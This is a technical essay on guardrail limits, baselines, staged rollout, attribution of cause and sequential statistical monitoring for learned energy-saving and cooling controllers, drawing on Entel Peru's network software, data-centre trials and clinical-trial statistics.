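For equipment, the calculation starts from the point of damage and works backwards. In a hypothetical server room, the machines slow down at 32°C. After a cooling fault the air warms by half a degree a minute, and detecting the fault and switching controllers takes eight minutes, so the air warms by 4°C before the fallback acts. The sensors may also read 1°C too low. The limit therefore has to be 27°C, which is 3°C above the baseline of 24°C. Halving the eight minutes would widen this margin to 5°C and give the policy more room to save energy.

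#### Benefits already won

Drug regulators also ask how much of an existing benefit a new treatment may give up. The FDA's example is streptokinase, an older drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. Pooled trials had found that it lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 at the low end of the estimate. The FDA judged on clinical grounds that a successor should keep at least half of the benefit, so the margin for the newer drug reteplase was 1.05 percentage points, half of the lower figure. The trial ruled out a larger loss, and the FDA approved the drug.

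A mobile company can reason in the same way. If new antennas cut dropped calls from 0.60% to 0.40% last year, a margin of 0.20 percentage points would let the policy undo the whole improvement, and a margin of 0.10 points would preserve half of it. But the fraction preserved is a poor guide on its own, because if the antennas had cut the rate from 2.40% to 0.40%, preserving half the improvement would still allow dropped calls to reach 1.40%. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) makes the same objection for drugs, stating that a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

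#### When the sources conflict

Sometimes the smallest margin the data can support is too large to defend. In a rural cell with 40 calls a night, one dropped call is 2.5% of the total, so the data cannot support a margin of 0.10 percentage points. The European Medicines Agency rejects setting a margin at whatever a clinical trial can achieve. The mobile company can instead pool many rural cells, measure for longer, or leave the old rule in control of those cells.

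Drug regulators differ on whether a large gain justifies a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. The European draft weighs advantages only after the trial has demonstrated them, not when they are assumed at the planning stage. It also strongly discourages changing a margin after the trial, because it is hard to show that the results did not influence the change. The European position is better for energy saving, where forecasts are easy to produce and the people who make them often want the project to go ahead. The $600 in the calculation above should therefore come from a measured trial or the low end of a forecast.

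### Entel Peru's energy-saving system

The most detailed public description of such limits in a live network is in Entel Peru's *ANL Assessment and evidences*, a slide deck from January 2026. It answers TM Forum's *GB1059H RAN Energy Efficiency Optimization Questionnaire v1.0.0*, which the industry association uses to rate how far operators have automated energy saving. Entel Peru gives its system an autonomy level of 3.39. The software is Huawei's iPowerStar, and operators can enter their own energy and service targets in it, according to GSMA's *Huawei*.

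In each sector, the area that one side of a mast serves, a basic cell provides coverage and further cells add capacity. When traffic is light, the capacity cells switch off and the basic cell takes over their users. The software's main decision is where to set the load threshold for switching them off. A higher threshold lets cells stay off for longer and saves more energy, but crowds more users onto the basic cell. According to the slides, Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the threshold.

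One safeguard applies before any cell is shut down. Entel Peru enters a guaranteed download speed, and the software models how speed falls as load rises in the sector. It then calculates the highest load at which the basic cell can still deliver that speed, and prevents shutdown whenever the load would exceed that level. This is an absolute limit on a predicted outcome, so its reliability depends on the model's accuracy.

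#### Seven indicators and one score

Once a day the software combines seven indicators into a single score. Entel Peru presents the weights as examples.

| Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|
| Download throughput | 0.50 |
| Dropped calls | 0.15 |
| Success in connecting a phone to the network | 0.10 |
| Success in setting up a data channel | 0.10 |
| Upload throughput | 0.05 |
| Successful handovers between frequencies | 0.05 |
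| Successful handovers within a frequency | 0.05 |

The software then subtracts a weighted score for the past seven days from the latest day's score and compares the difference, d, with two thresholds:

- If d is above T₁, service is good, and the software raises the load threshold to save more energy.
- If d lies between T₂ and T₁, it keeps the current setting and continues to watch.
- If d is below T₂, it lowers the load threshold by some steps.

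The gap between T₁ and T₂ keeps small daily fluctuations from pushing the setting back and forth.

Entel Peru's example scores for seven days are 2.1, 2.3, 2.0, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5 and 1.9. It doesn't publish the thresholds or the weights of the days, so this calculation uses equal weights and invented thresholds of T₁ = 0.10 and T₂ = −0.20. The seven scores average 2.26, so d is 1.9 − 2.26 = −0.36, which is below T₂, and the software saves less energy. If the last score had been 2.3, the average would have been 2.31 and d about −0.01, between the thresholds, and the software would have kept its setting. If the last score had been 2.6, the average would have been 2.36 and d 0.24, above T₁, and the software would have saved more energy.

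A small ambiguity in how the average is defined can change the decision. If the average covers only the six earlier days, it is 2.32 and d is −0.42, so with T₂ at −0.40 the software would back off. With all seven days in the average, it would hold. The baseline field in a specification has to include such details, and it should also record that energy saving was already running during the past week.

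#### How a gain in throughput hides dropped calls

Entel Peru doesn't explain how it converts an indicator into points. The simplest method is to take each indicator's percentage change for the better or worse and multiply it by its weight. Suppose download throughput rises by 35% while dropped calls double, from 0.40% to 0.80%, and nothing else changes:

0.50 × 35 − 0.15 × 100 = 17.5 − 15 = +2.5

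The score improves by 2.5% on a night when dropped calls are far above a limit of 0.50%. With smaller changes, a 10% gain in throughput adds 5 points to the score, enough to offset a one-third rise in dropped calls to 0.53%, which is also above the limit.

These two changes can have the same cause. If 90 users each get 20 megabits per second and 10 users at the edge of the cell each get 2, the average is 18.2. If those 10 lose their connections, the average among the remaining users is 20, so the indicator with the largest weight improves by almost 10%.

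The choice of scale can matter more than the weights. If the software scores the share of calls that do not drop, the doubling takes that share from 99.6% to 99.2%, a relative fall of 0.4%. Multiplied by 0.15, this fall lowers the score by 0.06 points, and a throughput gain of just over 0.12% is enough to offset it.

#### The step-back rule

Entel Peru's software has a check that addresses this problem. For each key indicator, it uses hourly data from the past week to calculate a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. It classes the latest day as bad if the indicator is at or below

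μ − 2σ

This formula is for indicators that should be high. For dropped calls, which should be low, the limit has to be μ + 2σ. If a single indicator is bad, the software lowers the load threshold, even when it would have raised the threshold or left it alone based on the combined score.

With a mean dropped-call rate of 0.40% and a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, the limit is 0.48%. Both of the hidden increases above, to 0.53% and 0.80%, would trigger the automatic fallback.

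The limit comes entirely from normal variation, so customers with the most erratic service get the least protection. In a sector with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, dropped calls could reach 0.70% before the software reacted, while in a very steady sector with a standard deviation of 0.01 it would react at 0.42%. A declared margin of 0.10 percentage points would put the limit at 0.50% in both sectors, although the erratic one would need a longer time window to avoid frequent false alarms.

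Entel Peru describes software that compares download throughput with the value expected at the sector's traffic level, because throughput normally falls when traffic rises. Slow downloads on a busy evening therefore count as deterioration only if throughput is outside the normal range for that level of traffic.

#### The log of cells under "KPI penalty"

The deck also reproduces a log from 31 December 2025 with 16 failed attempts to deliver new energy-saving settings, which the software had generated about 29 hours earlier. The recorded reason for each failure is that one or more indicators had deteriorated, "so that the cell is under KPI penalty". Entel Peru adds that the software will roll back to improve the indicator.

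| Deteriorated indicators | Entries |
|---|---|
| Poor signal quality and weak coverage | 6 |
| Download throughput only | 4 |
| Weak coverage only | 3 |
| Poor signal quality only | 2 |
| Download throughput and poor signal quality | 1 |

Signal quality here is the share of phones' reports in the lowest grades, 0 to 6, and weak coverage is the share of their measurements that show a weak signal. Neither is among the seven indicators in the example score, so in 11 of the 16 entries the software blocked a change because of indicators that the score doesn't include. This is good evidence for keeping separate checks, although 16 entries from a screenshot aren't enough to estimate how often such cases occur. Entel Peru also doesn't report how large each deterioration was or how many cells passed.

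The software attributes a deterioration to energy saving by matching the hours when the indicator worsened with the hours when an energy-saving feature was active on the previous day. A match suggests that energy saving was the cause, but maintenance or a fault at night would also overlap with sleeping cells. A wrong attribution hardly matters when deciding whether to step back, because an unnecessary step only uses some extra electricity.

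### The case for a combined score

Separate limits can also miss a decline that is spread across the indicators. If each of the seven indicators may worsen by 10% and all of them worsen by 8%, no limit is broken. The combined score, however, falls by 8%, which would break a limit of 5%.

Separate limits also produce more false alarms. If seven independent checks each raise a false alarm on 2% of days, there will be at least one false alarm on about 13% of days. Limits alone also don't show which of two acceptable settings is better. An algorithm that adjusts a load threshold every day needs a way to rank such settings, and a score provides one.

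Schultzberg and colleagues discuss the same choice in software experiments, where companies call a combined score an overall evaluation criterion. A single score avoids contradictory results, but designing one takes long research and agreement across the company. Experimenters may also struggle to interpret it, and it often leaves out indicators that don't need to improve but shouldn't get worse. Spotify prefers explicit rules for separate indicators.

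The two approaches combine well if the limits are applied first, as in Luo and colleagues' cooling trial, and the score ranks only the settings that pass. A gain in throughput then cannot offset a breach. Other operators' designs are less strict about this order. Ooredoo Kuwait (2026), which also uses iPowerStar, lists throughput, traffic and coverage as constraints on energy saving. Its software simulates each candidate setting, subtracts a large penalty from the score if performance would fall below a target, and recommends the highest-scoring setting for a person to confirm. The penalty works as a limit only if it is large enough. For example, a setting that misses the target but scores 95 before a penalty of 10 would still beat a safe setting that scores 80.

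China Mobile Fujian (2025) sets the relative weights of energy saving and customer experience in advance. When savings fall short of their weight, the software raises the threshold for energy saving. When savings exceed their weight and customer experience has degraded, it rolls back or lowers the threshold. Read literally, these rules would still raise the threshold when experience has degraded but savings are too low. A separate limit on service, checked before the weights, would prevent this.

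## Comparing the policy with what would have happened without it

A margin limits the change from a baseline, and the baseline is hard to know once the policy is running. Suppose 0.55% of calls drop on a night when the learned policy is in control, against the usual 0.40%. If there was a storm that night, the old controller, a hand-written rule, might have done just as badly. Nobody can run the same cells on the same night under both controllers, so one of the two results is always an estimate. In shadow running, the operator measures the old controller's results and estimates how the policy would have done. In the other arrangements the policy is in control, and the operator estimates the old controller's results from other cells, other nights or a model.

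### Shadow running

A policy in shadow makes decisions that the software records but does not carry out, as with the hotel policy of Ali and colleagues. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned shadow phase for the liquid cooling of supercomputers. The existing system would stay in control of a real data centre while operators compared its decisions with the policy's.

Shadow running carries almost no risk, and it exposes practical faults such as missing inputs, late decisions and commands outside the action limits. It also shows where the policy disagrees with the old controller, but it doesn't show which is right.

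Shadow running cannot show what the policy's decisions would have done to the system. Suppose the policy would put a cell to sleep at 01:00, but the old controller keeps it awake. At 01:15 the policy's input shows an awake cell with its own users, a situation its own decision would have prevented. Every decision in the record therefore starts from a state the old controller produced, and mistakes that build up over several steps never appear. Shadow running also doesn't test the path from the policy to the equipment, where connections can be lost, as Mulayim and colleagues warn.

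### Canary release with a control group

A canary release runs the policy on a small share of the system and keeps the old controller on the rest. If 15 of a district's 300 cells run the policy and 285 run the hand-written rule, a storm affects both groups, so the difference in their performance is a reasonable estimate of the policy's effect. The operator should choose the 15 cells at random, because engineers tend to pick quiet cells for a first trial.

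Even similar groups can differ before the trial starts. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) compared two internet links that carry Netflix video. During a week when both links ran the same software, most measurements matched, but one link had 20% more sessions with interrupted playback. Comparing the groups beforehand reveals such differences.

Some release software checks the canary against fixed limits instead of a control group. Flagger's *Metrics Analysis* documents a tool that automates canary releases of web services. In its example, the tool checks every minute that at least 99% of requests succeed and that 99% of them finish within 500 milliseconds, and it rolls the release back automatically if performance drops. Fixed limits let a good system become much worse and still pass. And if a shared database fails, a harmless new version fails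 the check, even though the old version would fail it too.

#### When the policy affects the control group

A control group is useful only if the policy does not affect it. Neighbouring cells can fail this condition when the policy puts cells to sleep, because the sleeping cells' users move to them. In a simulated network, Riggio (2026, *rApp Observability*) found that traffic displaced by energy saving changed the indicators of nearby cells. Suppose the dropped-call rate would be 0.40% in both groups without the policy. With the policy, it rises to 0.52% in the policy's cells, and the extra users raise it to 0.46% in the neighbouring control cells. The measured difference is 0.06 percentage points, which is within a margin of 0.10, but the true worsening in the policy's cells is 0.12 points, which exceeds the margin.

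Suppose a share p of the system runs the policy and the rest runs the old controller. Let T(p) be an indicator's average under the policy and C(p) its average under the old controller. A canary release measures T(p) − C(p), but the effect of a full release is T(1) − C(0). The two are equal when neither average depends on p.

Spang and colleagues show that a difference between two groups sharing a link can be far from the effect of switching everyone. In a laboratory test, ten applications shared one link, and each opened either one connection or two. However many used two, they got twice the throughput of those using one. But when all ten used two, throughput was no better than when all used one, and the share of retransmitted data was three times as high.

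An experiment at Netflix showed the opposite error. Netflix had capped the data rate of its video during the pandemic to relieve congestion. For five days, the experiment capped 95% of the traffic on one of two links and 5% on the other. Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, so an ordinary canary comparison would have made the cap look harmful. But compared with uncapped sessions on the other link, throughput on the mostly capped link was 12% higher for capped sessions and 16% higher for the few uncapped ones. The uncapped sessions gained more because they benefited from the reduced congestion without being slowed themselves.

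The usual remedy is to assign whole groups of interacting units together. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that practitioners typically make these clusters large enough that their influence on one another is negligible. For the mobile company, a cluster could be a district, with the cells along its border left out of the comparison. The drawback is that the company would have far fewer units to compare, with 40 districts instead of 12,000 cells.

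#### Savings that move next door

In buildings, heat crosses walls in the same way. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulated five cold days in a building with two zones. A predictive controller, not a learned policy, lowered the temperature in one zone, which cut the cost of heating it from $10.17 to $8.34. But heat then flowed in from the other zone, whose heating cost rose from $30.49 to $31.70. The building as a whole therefore saved $0.62, not the $1.83 measured in the first zone alone.

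When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error depends only on the walls. In this example, the outer walls pass 45 watts for each degree of temperature difference, and the inner walls pass 90. Keeping the zone 2°C cooler for a day reduces the heat lost through the outer walls by 45 W/°C × 2°C × 24 h = 2.16 kWh, which is the real saving. It also draws 90 W/°C × 2°C × 24 h = 4.32 kWh from next door through the inner walls. A meter in the cooler zone therefore registers a saving of 6.48 kWh, three times the real one, and in a room with no outer wall, none of the registered saving would be real.

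Khabbazi and Kircher cite a review of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the researchers controlled only part of the building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing between that part and the rest. Metering the whole building helps, but comparing different days instead of different rooms would not, because the neighbouring rooms use more energy on the same days that the controlled room uses less. Khabbazi and Kircher also derive a correction from room temperatures and the heat flow through each wall, but the wall values are difficult to estimate and the method still needs a field test.

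### Alternating periods

An operator can also run a switchback experiment, which alternates the whole area between the policy and the old controller, as Luo and colleagues did with their chillers. Because neighbouring cells all switch together, this largely prevents cells under one controller from affecting cells under the other.

Spang and colleagues used their Netflix data to imitate such an experiment, taking some days from the mostly capped link and others from the mostly uncapped one. The estimates agreed closely with those from the full experiment. They also imitated a before-and-after comparison with the cap starting on the Friday, but its estimates were wrong for throughput and two other measurements, probably because people watch more or at different times at weekends. In a later week with no cap on either link, before-and-after comparisons showed false effects in most of the measurements,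 while comparisons using alternating days showed none.

Random order is safer than strict alternation. If the policy runs every second night and a maintenance crew also works every second night, all the crew's work could fall on the policy's nights.

The length of each period is a compromise, which *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes as central to these experiments. Frequent switching keeps the two sets of periods alike in weather and season, but longer periods give the effects of the previous controller more time to fade. In a building with heavy walls, a temperature difference left by the previous controller might halve every six hours, so 79% of it would remain after two hours and about 6% after a day. The operator could run each controller for four days and discard the first day's data, but twelve weeks would then contain only 21 periods instead of 84 one-day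 periods.

More frequent readings cannot make up for the lost periods. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that these experiments can produce many observations but few independent assignments. A five-hour night has twenty quarter-hour readings, but a single storm can distort all of them. Spang and colleagues in effect count each period as one data point and suggest starting with periods of one day as a cautious choice for network software.

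Some effects last longer than any practical alternation period. If a customer leaves after a month of poor service, alternating controllers nightly cannot show which one was responsible. Similarly, Luo and colleagues could not detect slow wear on the chillers by alternating controllers daily.

### A model of expected values

If the operator has neither a comparable area nor permission to keep switching controllers, it can fit a model to records from before the policy started. The model predicts what the indicator would have been under the old controller, given the weather, the load and the day of the week, and the operator compares the measured value with this prediction. Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues (2012) sought similar statistical methods in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* because changing weather and occupancy make it impossible to compare two building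 controllers under equal conditions.

Suppose that under the old controller, an office's cooling used 200 kilowatt-hours on days averaging 18°C and another 15 for each degree above that. A model based on this pattern predicts 350 kilowatt-hours for a 28°C day. If the policy uses 322, it appears to save 8%. But if the prediction could be off by 5% either way, the real saving is anywhere from about 3% to 12%. If it could be off by 15%, the policy might have saved 20% or used 8% more than the old controller. Averaging over many days reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a model that always predicts too much on humid days.

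*Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) states that even the best building models often have errors of 15% or more, which is about the size of the saving they are used to measure. Among the 12 earlier field studies it reviews, those that controlled a whole building and compared measurements of the old and new controllers reported an average cost saving of 15%. The average was 26% where the old controller was only simulated, and 36% where researchers controlled only part of a building. With so few studies, differences in equipment and climate could explain some of the gap, but it is in the direction that these errors would produce.

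Errors can be much smaller in a well-measured plant. Zhang and colleagues fitted a simulated copy of a data centre to historical records, and its estimates of the cooling plant's total power were off by 1.86% on average. Their 4.09% saving still needs care, because they calculated it in this simulation, not from live operation. Some of the simulation's errors cancel because both the old controller and the policy ran in it, but errors that occur only at the policy's settings remain, and the policy consistently chose colder chilled water than the old controller.

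A model of expected values also goes out of date. New tenants, new antennas or a summer hotter than any on record can change the indicator, and the whole change then looks like an effect of the policy.

### From shadow to full control

These methods suit different stages of a release. Naug and colleagues propose four phases for their cooling policies:

1. Train and test the policy in the simulator, and develop the rules that stop it from breaking temperature or power limits.
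2. Run it on a small physical cooling system built for testing.
3. Run it in shadow in a real data centre.
4. Give it supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant, then extend its control.

They have not yet carried out this plan, and it has no numerical conditions for moving from one phase to the next. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) is more explicit, although its controller allocates computing effort during the training of another model and does not run a plant. That controller leaves shadow mode only after it has seen a minimum number of cases, each of its nine possible actions has occurred at least once, and its predictions have beaten chance for a set number of cases in a row. The requirement on actions is easy to forget, but without it a policy could leave shadow mode after a quiet month in which it may never have had to wake a cell quickly.

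The operator can widen the policy's operating range in steps, as well as the share of the system it controls. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a learned driving policy could request speeds of up to 35 kilometres per hour, but a separate safety layer limited the real car to 15 kilometres per hour in the first road tests.

In large-scale software release, engineers typically start with 1% or 5% of traffic and raise the share while watching for trouble. Spang and colleagues recommend taking measurements at each increase. If the control group's results change as the share grows, the new software is affecting the old. They also warn that gradual release is biased against some good software. In their laboratory, connections that spaced out their data evenly got 50% lower throughput than the others whenever only some connections did this, but lost none when all of them did, so a company that stopped at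 5% would have rejected an improvement.

The next table combines these ideas in an invented plan for a mobile company with 40 districts of 300 cells.

| Stage | What the policy controls | What must hold before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, 4 weeks | Nothing | No command outside the action limits, at least 100 examples of each kind of command, and an explanation for every large disagreement with the old rule |
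| First live cells, 2 weeks | 15 cells, 1 to 4 a.m. | No breach, and one successful practice return to the old rule |
| One district, 8 weeks | 300 cells on randomly chosen nights | Even the unfavourable end of the estimate is below 0.10 percentage points of extra dropped calls, and neighbouring districts are no worse |
| Ten districts, 3 months | 3,000 cells every night, including nights with large events | Each district meets its limits separately |
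| Full control | 38 districts | Two districts stay on the old rule for comparison |

The 15 live cells carry too few calls to reveal a small change, so their purpose is to catch gross failures. Measurement starts when the policy runs across a whole district. The company gives up 5% of its possible savings by never using the policy in two districts, but without those districts it would have no current baseline after the release.

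### A baseline that moves with the policy

Many monitors compare today's value with a recent average, such as the past week's in Entel Peru's software. The average adjusts automatically to seasons and new equipment, but also to damage caused by the policy.

Suppose download speed starts at 20 megabits per second and falls by 0.5% a day, and the margin allows it to be up to 3% below the average of the previous seven days. That average is centred on four days ago, so today's speed is always about 4 × 0.5% = 2% below it.

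| Day | Speed (megabits per second) | Below the past-week average | Below the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19.3 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 14 | 18.6 | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 30 | 17.2 | 2.0% | 14.0% |

The monitor never reports a breach, although customers' speeds have fallen by 14% after 30 days. With this window and margin, it misses any steady decline slower than about 0.75% a day, however long the decline lasts.

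Medical regulators call the same problem bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a manufacturer whose every new version is a little worse on one measure of accuracy and improves by half as much on another. Quality declined steadily under an approval rule that compared each version only with the last approved one, but a rule that required each version to be acceptable against all earlier approved versions kept the decline under control.

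The monitor also needs a fixed baseline, such as the average of the four weeks before the policy started. In the example, the speed falls more than 3% below its starting value on day 7. The past-week comparison is still useful because it reacts to sudden drops without being distorted by seasonal changes.

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it goes out of date as conditions change. If traffic in a seaside district doubles in July, speeds fall under any controller, and a baseline from March produces a false alarm every day. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) raises the same objection for medical software, where the earlier protections against bio-creep assume that the data do not change over time. The operator can use a model to adjust the fixed baseline for traffic, or compare the decline with any decline in the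 districts still on the old rule. If the operator replaces the baseline instead, the person responsible for the limit should record why, since a baseline replaced every month acts like a moving average that updates more slowly.

### Several controllers on the same cells

A good baseline can show that service became worse, but not which controller caused it. The cause is harder to identify in open radio networks, because an operator can install control programs from several companies in the same network. Programs called xApps act within a second, and slower ones called rApps act over seconds or minutes. One program may save energy while others balance load or adjust handovers, the transfers of a moving phone between cells.

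*xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter, such as transmission power. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect the same indicator. For example, antenna tilt and handover settings both change where phones switch cells. In an implicit conflict, a parameter affects an indicator that nobody had linked to it, so the conflict becomes apparent only during operation.

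Their detection method starts when an indicator falls below its threshold. It looks for a parameter that changed at that moment, then checks which programs set it and which indicators it should affect. It classified every case correctly in about half a millisecond, but the test used five made-up programs whose links the researchers had defined. The detector in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) also begins with the latest parameter change.

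The most recent change before a problem is often not its cause. Suppose the energy-saving program puts a cell to sleep at 02:00:00, and its users crowd onto a neighbouring cell over the next 15 seconds. At 02:00:10 the load-balancing program makes a harmless adjustment to that neighbour, and at 02:00:15 speeds fall. The adjustment came last, but the sleeping cell caused the drop. A similar drop could also come from a crowd leaving a stadium, or from two changes that would each have been harmless alone.

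#### Scoring the possible causes

Riggio's method logs every action of every program and looks for abrupt shifts in each cell's indicators. For each shift it lists the actions on that cell during the previous 60 seconds. If there are several, each gets the average of three scores between 0 and 1:

- **History.** Do the program's past actions help to predict this indicator, beyond what the indicator's own past predicts?
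- **Local effect.** How much did the indicator change after the action, minus the change in a similar neighbouring cell? If speed fell from 50 to 40 in the affected cell and from 48 to 45 in the neighbour, the effect is −10 − (−3) = −7. Dividing its size by the indicator's normal variation, say 8, gives 0.88.
- **Recency.** The score is e^(−0.05t), where t is the number of seconds since the action.

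In the example above, suppose the operator's log links the sleeping cell to its neighbour, so both actions are candidates. With invented scores of 0.95 for history, 0.88 for local effect and 0.47 for recency, energy saving averages 0.77. Load balancing is more recent, so it scores 0.78 for recency, but it scores 0.40 for history and 0.50 for local effect and averages only 0.56. The method therefore identifies energy saving as the cause. If the averages had been less than 0.1 apart, it would have reported the cause as ambiguous.

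Riggio tested this on 21 simulated cells with 200 users and three programs, with ten one-hour runs per scenario. Ranking by recency alone means blaming the latest change made to the cell, so the experiment also tests that habit.

| Scenario | Correct cause, recency alone | Correct cause, combined score |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time, at least 90 seconds apart | 93% | 97% |
| Overlapping actions on the same cells | 52% | 71% |

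In a third scenario, with overlapping actions on different cells, the combined score was right 94% of the time. Most of the additional errors came from traffic that energy saving had pushed into neighbouring cells. In the hardest scenario, the true cause was among the top two candidates 91% of the time. The method classified 24% of the cases in that scenario as ambiguous, and in 89% of these ambiguous cases the true cause was among the candidates it reported.

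Attributing shifts to actions would probably be harder on a live network. The simulated users downloaded at a constant rate, so the indicators lacked much of the variation that real traffic produces. If only one action falls within the 60-second window, the method also attributes the shift to it with full confidence, even if a stadium crowd was the cause. Riggio suggests a minimum confidence below which the software would attribute the shift to an outside cause, but has not tested it. Because the comparison cell is a neighbour, displaced traffic can also distort the local-effect score, just as it distorts a canary release.

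One simple precaution, based on the first scenario, is to allow only one program to change a given cell within any 90 seconds. For slower effects, the operator can switch each program off on its own randomly chosen nights and compare the results. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) proposes using data and a map of causes and effects to estimate how much each parameter contributed to a change. The estimate depends on the map being right.

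#### Deciding what to do about a conflict

Wadud and colleagues also compared ways to handle a conflict between two programs, in 500 simulated runs with four base stations and 100 users. One program requested very low transmission power to save energy, and the other requested high power to keep phones connected. A compromise value, chosen to keep each program's indicators as close as possible to their targets, reduced lost connections by about 17% compared with applying the latest request. Returning the power to its default produced the most lost connections, so a default is not necessarily safe.

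Many conflicts may not be worth correcting. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) and *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) both add a step that decides whether to intervene. In the second paper, four programs ran together in 30 simulations, and the software postponed action on 66.8% of conflicts, corrected 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. Its net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times that of a rule that corrected every conflict, but this figure depends on estimated costs. For a guardrail metric, the operator has already decided how much harm is too much, so a breach should lead to action regardless of the estimate.

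## Deciding from noisy data that a limit has been crossed

A monitor's readings are noisy even with a good baseline. In a district where 0.40% of calls drop on average under the hand-written rule, the nightly figure might have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. It would then exceed the 0.50% limit on about one night in 44 by chance alone.

A false alarm is a breach declared while the true level is still within the limit. A missed breach is a real crossing of the limit that is not declared. Even a correct alarm comes after some detection delay. The table shows how three rules perform if the policy raises the true rate to 0.55%.

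| Rule for declaring a breach | False alarm at a true rate of 0.40% | No alarm at a true rate of 0.55% | Nights of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night above 0.50% | 2.3% | 16% | 1 |
| One night above 0.55% | 0.1% | 50% | 1 |
| Four-night average above 0.50% | 0.003% | 2.3% | 4 |

Raising the alarm level removes most false alarms but misses half of the bad nights. Averaging over four nights reduces both errors, because the average varies half as much as a single night, but customers put up with bad service for longer. To reduce false alarms, misses and delay together, the operator needs more calls per night or less noise. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reduces noise in tests of software releases. It uses regression to remove variation that known facts about the users predict, which shortens the test.

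The right balance between false alarms and missed breaches depends on how much harm each does. A needless night under the old rule wastes some electricity, while a missed breach harms customers every night until somebody notices. Spotify likewise treats a missed deterioration as the main risk for a guardrail metric. But frequent false alarms also do harm, because engineers stop taking alarms seriously.

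### Several readings in a row

The simplest precaution is to declare a breach only after several consecutive readings exceed the limit. Suppose a monitor takes twenty readings a night and chance puts 5% of them over the limit. If the readings are independent, the probability that three given consecutive readings are all too high is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A rule that requires three in a row then raises a false alarm about once in 420 nights.

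However, consecutive readings are usually similar, because a rain shower or a busy hour affects several of them. If a high reading has a 60% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row becomes 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 1.8%. False alarms now occur about once a week, although only 5% of readings are high, as before.

Requiring three readings in a row over the limit is also slow, because one reading below it restarts the count. If harm puts 70% of readings over the limit, and readings are independent, the rule takes 6.4 readings on average to trigger, or more than an hour and a half. A single-reading rule would take about 20 minutes. The three-reading rule ignores how far a reading exceeds the limit, so the operator should add a higher limit at which one reading is enough.

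Measuring the false-alarm rate is safer than calculating it by multiplying probabilities. The operator can run the alarm rule over a year of the old controller's records and count the alarms. Subtracting the readings of comparable cells under the old controller also helps, because it removes much of the effect of weather and traffic, which make neighbouring readings alike.

### The cost of repeated looks

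A monitor can instead pool all the calls since midnight and test the growing total. A statistical test with a 5% error rate raises a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed, but only if the operator runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. If the monitor repeats the test every fifteen minutes and stops at the first positive result, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall false alarm rate rises above 5%.

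*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports how large this effect is for trials in which investigators check accumulating results at regular intervals. The last column shows the stricter rate per look that keeps the total error rate at 5%.

| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one false alarm, testing at 5% each time | Error rate per look for a total of 5% |
|---|---|---|
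| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The fifteen-minute schedule produces twenty looks a night, so the monitor would raise a false alarm about one night in four. The chance of a false alarm rises to 53% with 1,000 looks, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. The chance rises more slowly than it would with independent tests, where ten tests would give 40%, because successive looks share most of their data.

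A group sequential test looks at the data a fixed number of times and uses a stricter significance level at each look. Pocock illustrates it with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the investigators had planned five looks. At the last look, the difference was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the required 1.58% level, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

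### Confidence sequences

A group sequential test needs a planned end, but a monitor may run for years. A confidence sequence needs no planned end. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. The operator can therefore check the interval after every call and stop at any time without raising the total risk of a false alarm above 5%.

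The intervals have to be wider to achieve this. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give this formula for an average:

m ± s × √[ 2(tρ² + 1) / (t²ρ²) × ln( √(tρ² + 1) / α ) ]

Here m is the average of the first t observations, s is their standard deviation and α is the total error rate. The constant ρ, which the operator fixes in advance, determines the sample size at which the sequence is tightest.

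For dropped calls, each observation is 1 if the call drops and 0 if it does not. Suppose 0.58% of calls drop from midnight onwards, the limit is 0.50%, α is 0.05 and ρ is 0.01. After 50,000 calls, s is 0.0759 and tρ² is 5. The square root is 0.0137, so the interval extends 0.0137 × 0.0759 = 0.00104, or 0.104 percentage points, on each side of the observed rate.

| Calls so far | Dropped | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
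|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 290 | 0.51% to 0.65% | 0.48% to 0.68% |
| 100,000 | 580 | 0.53% to 0.63% | 0.51% to 0.65% |

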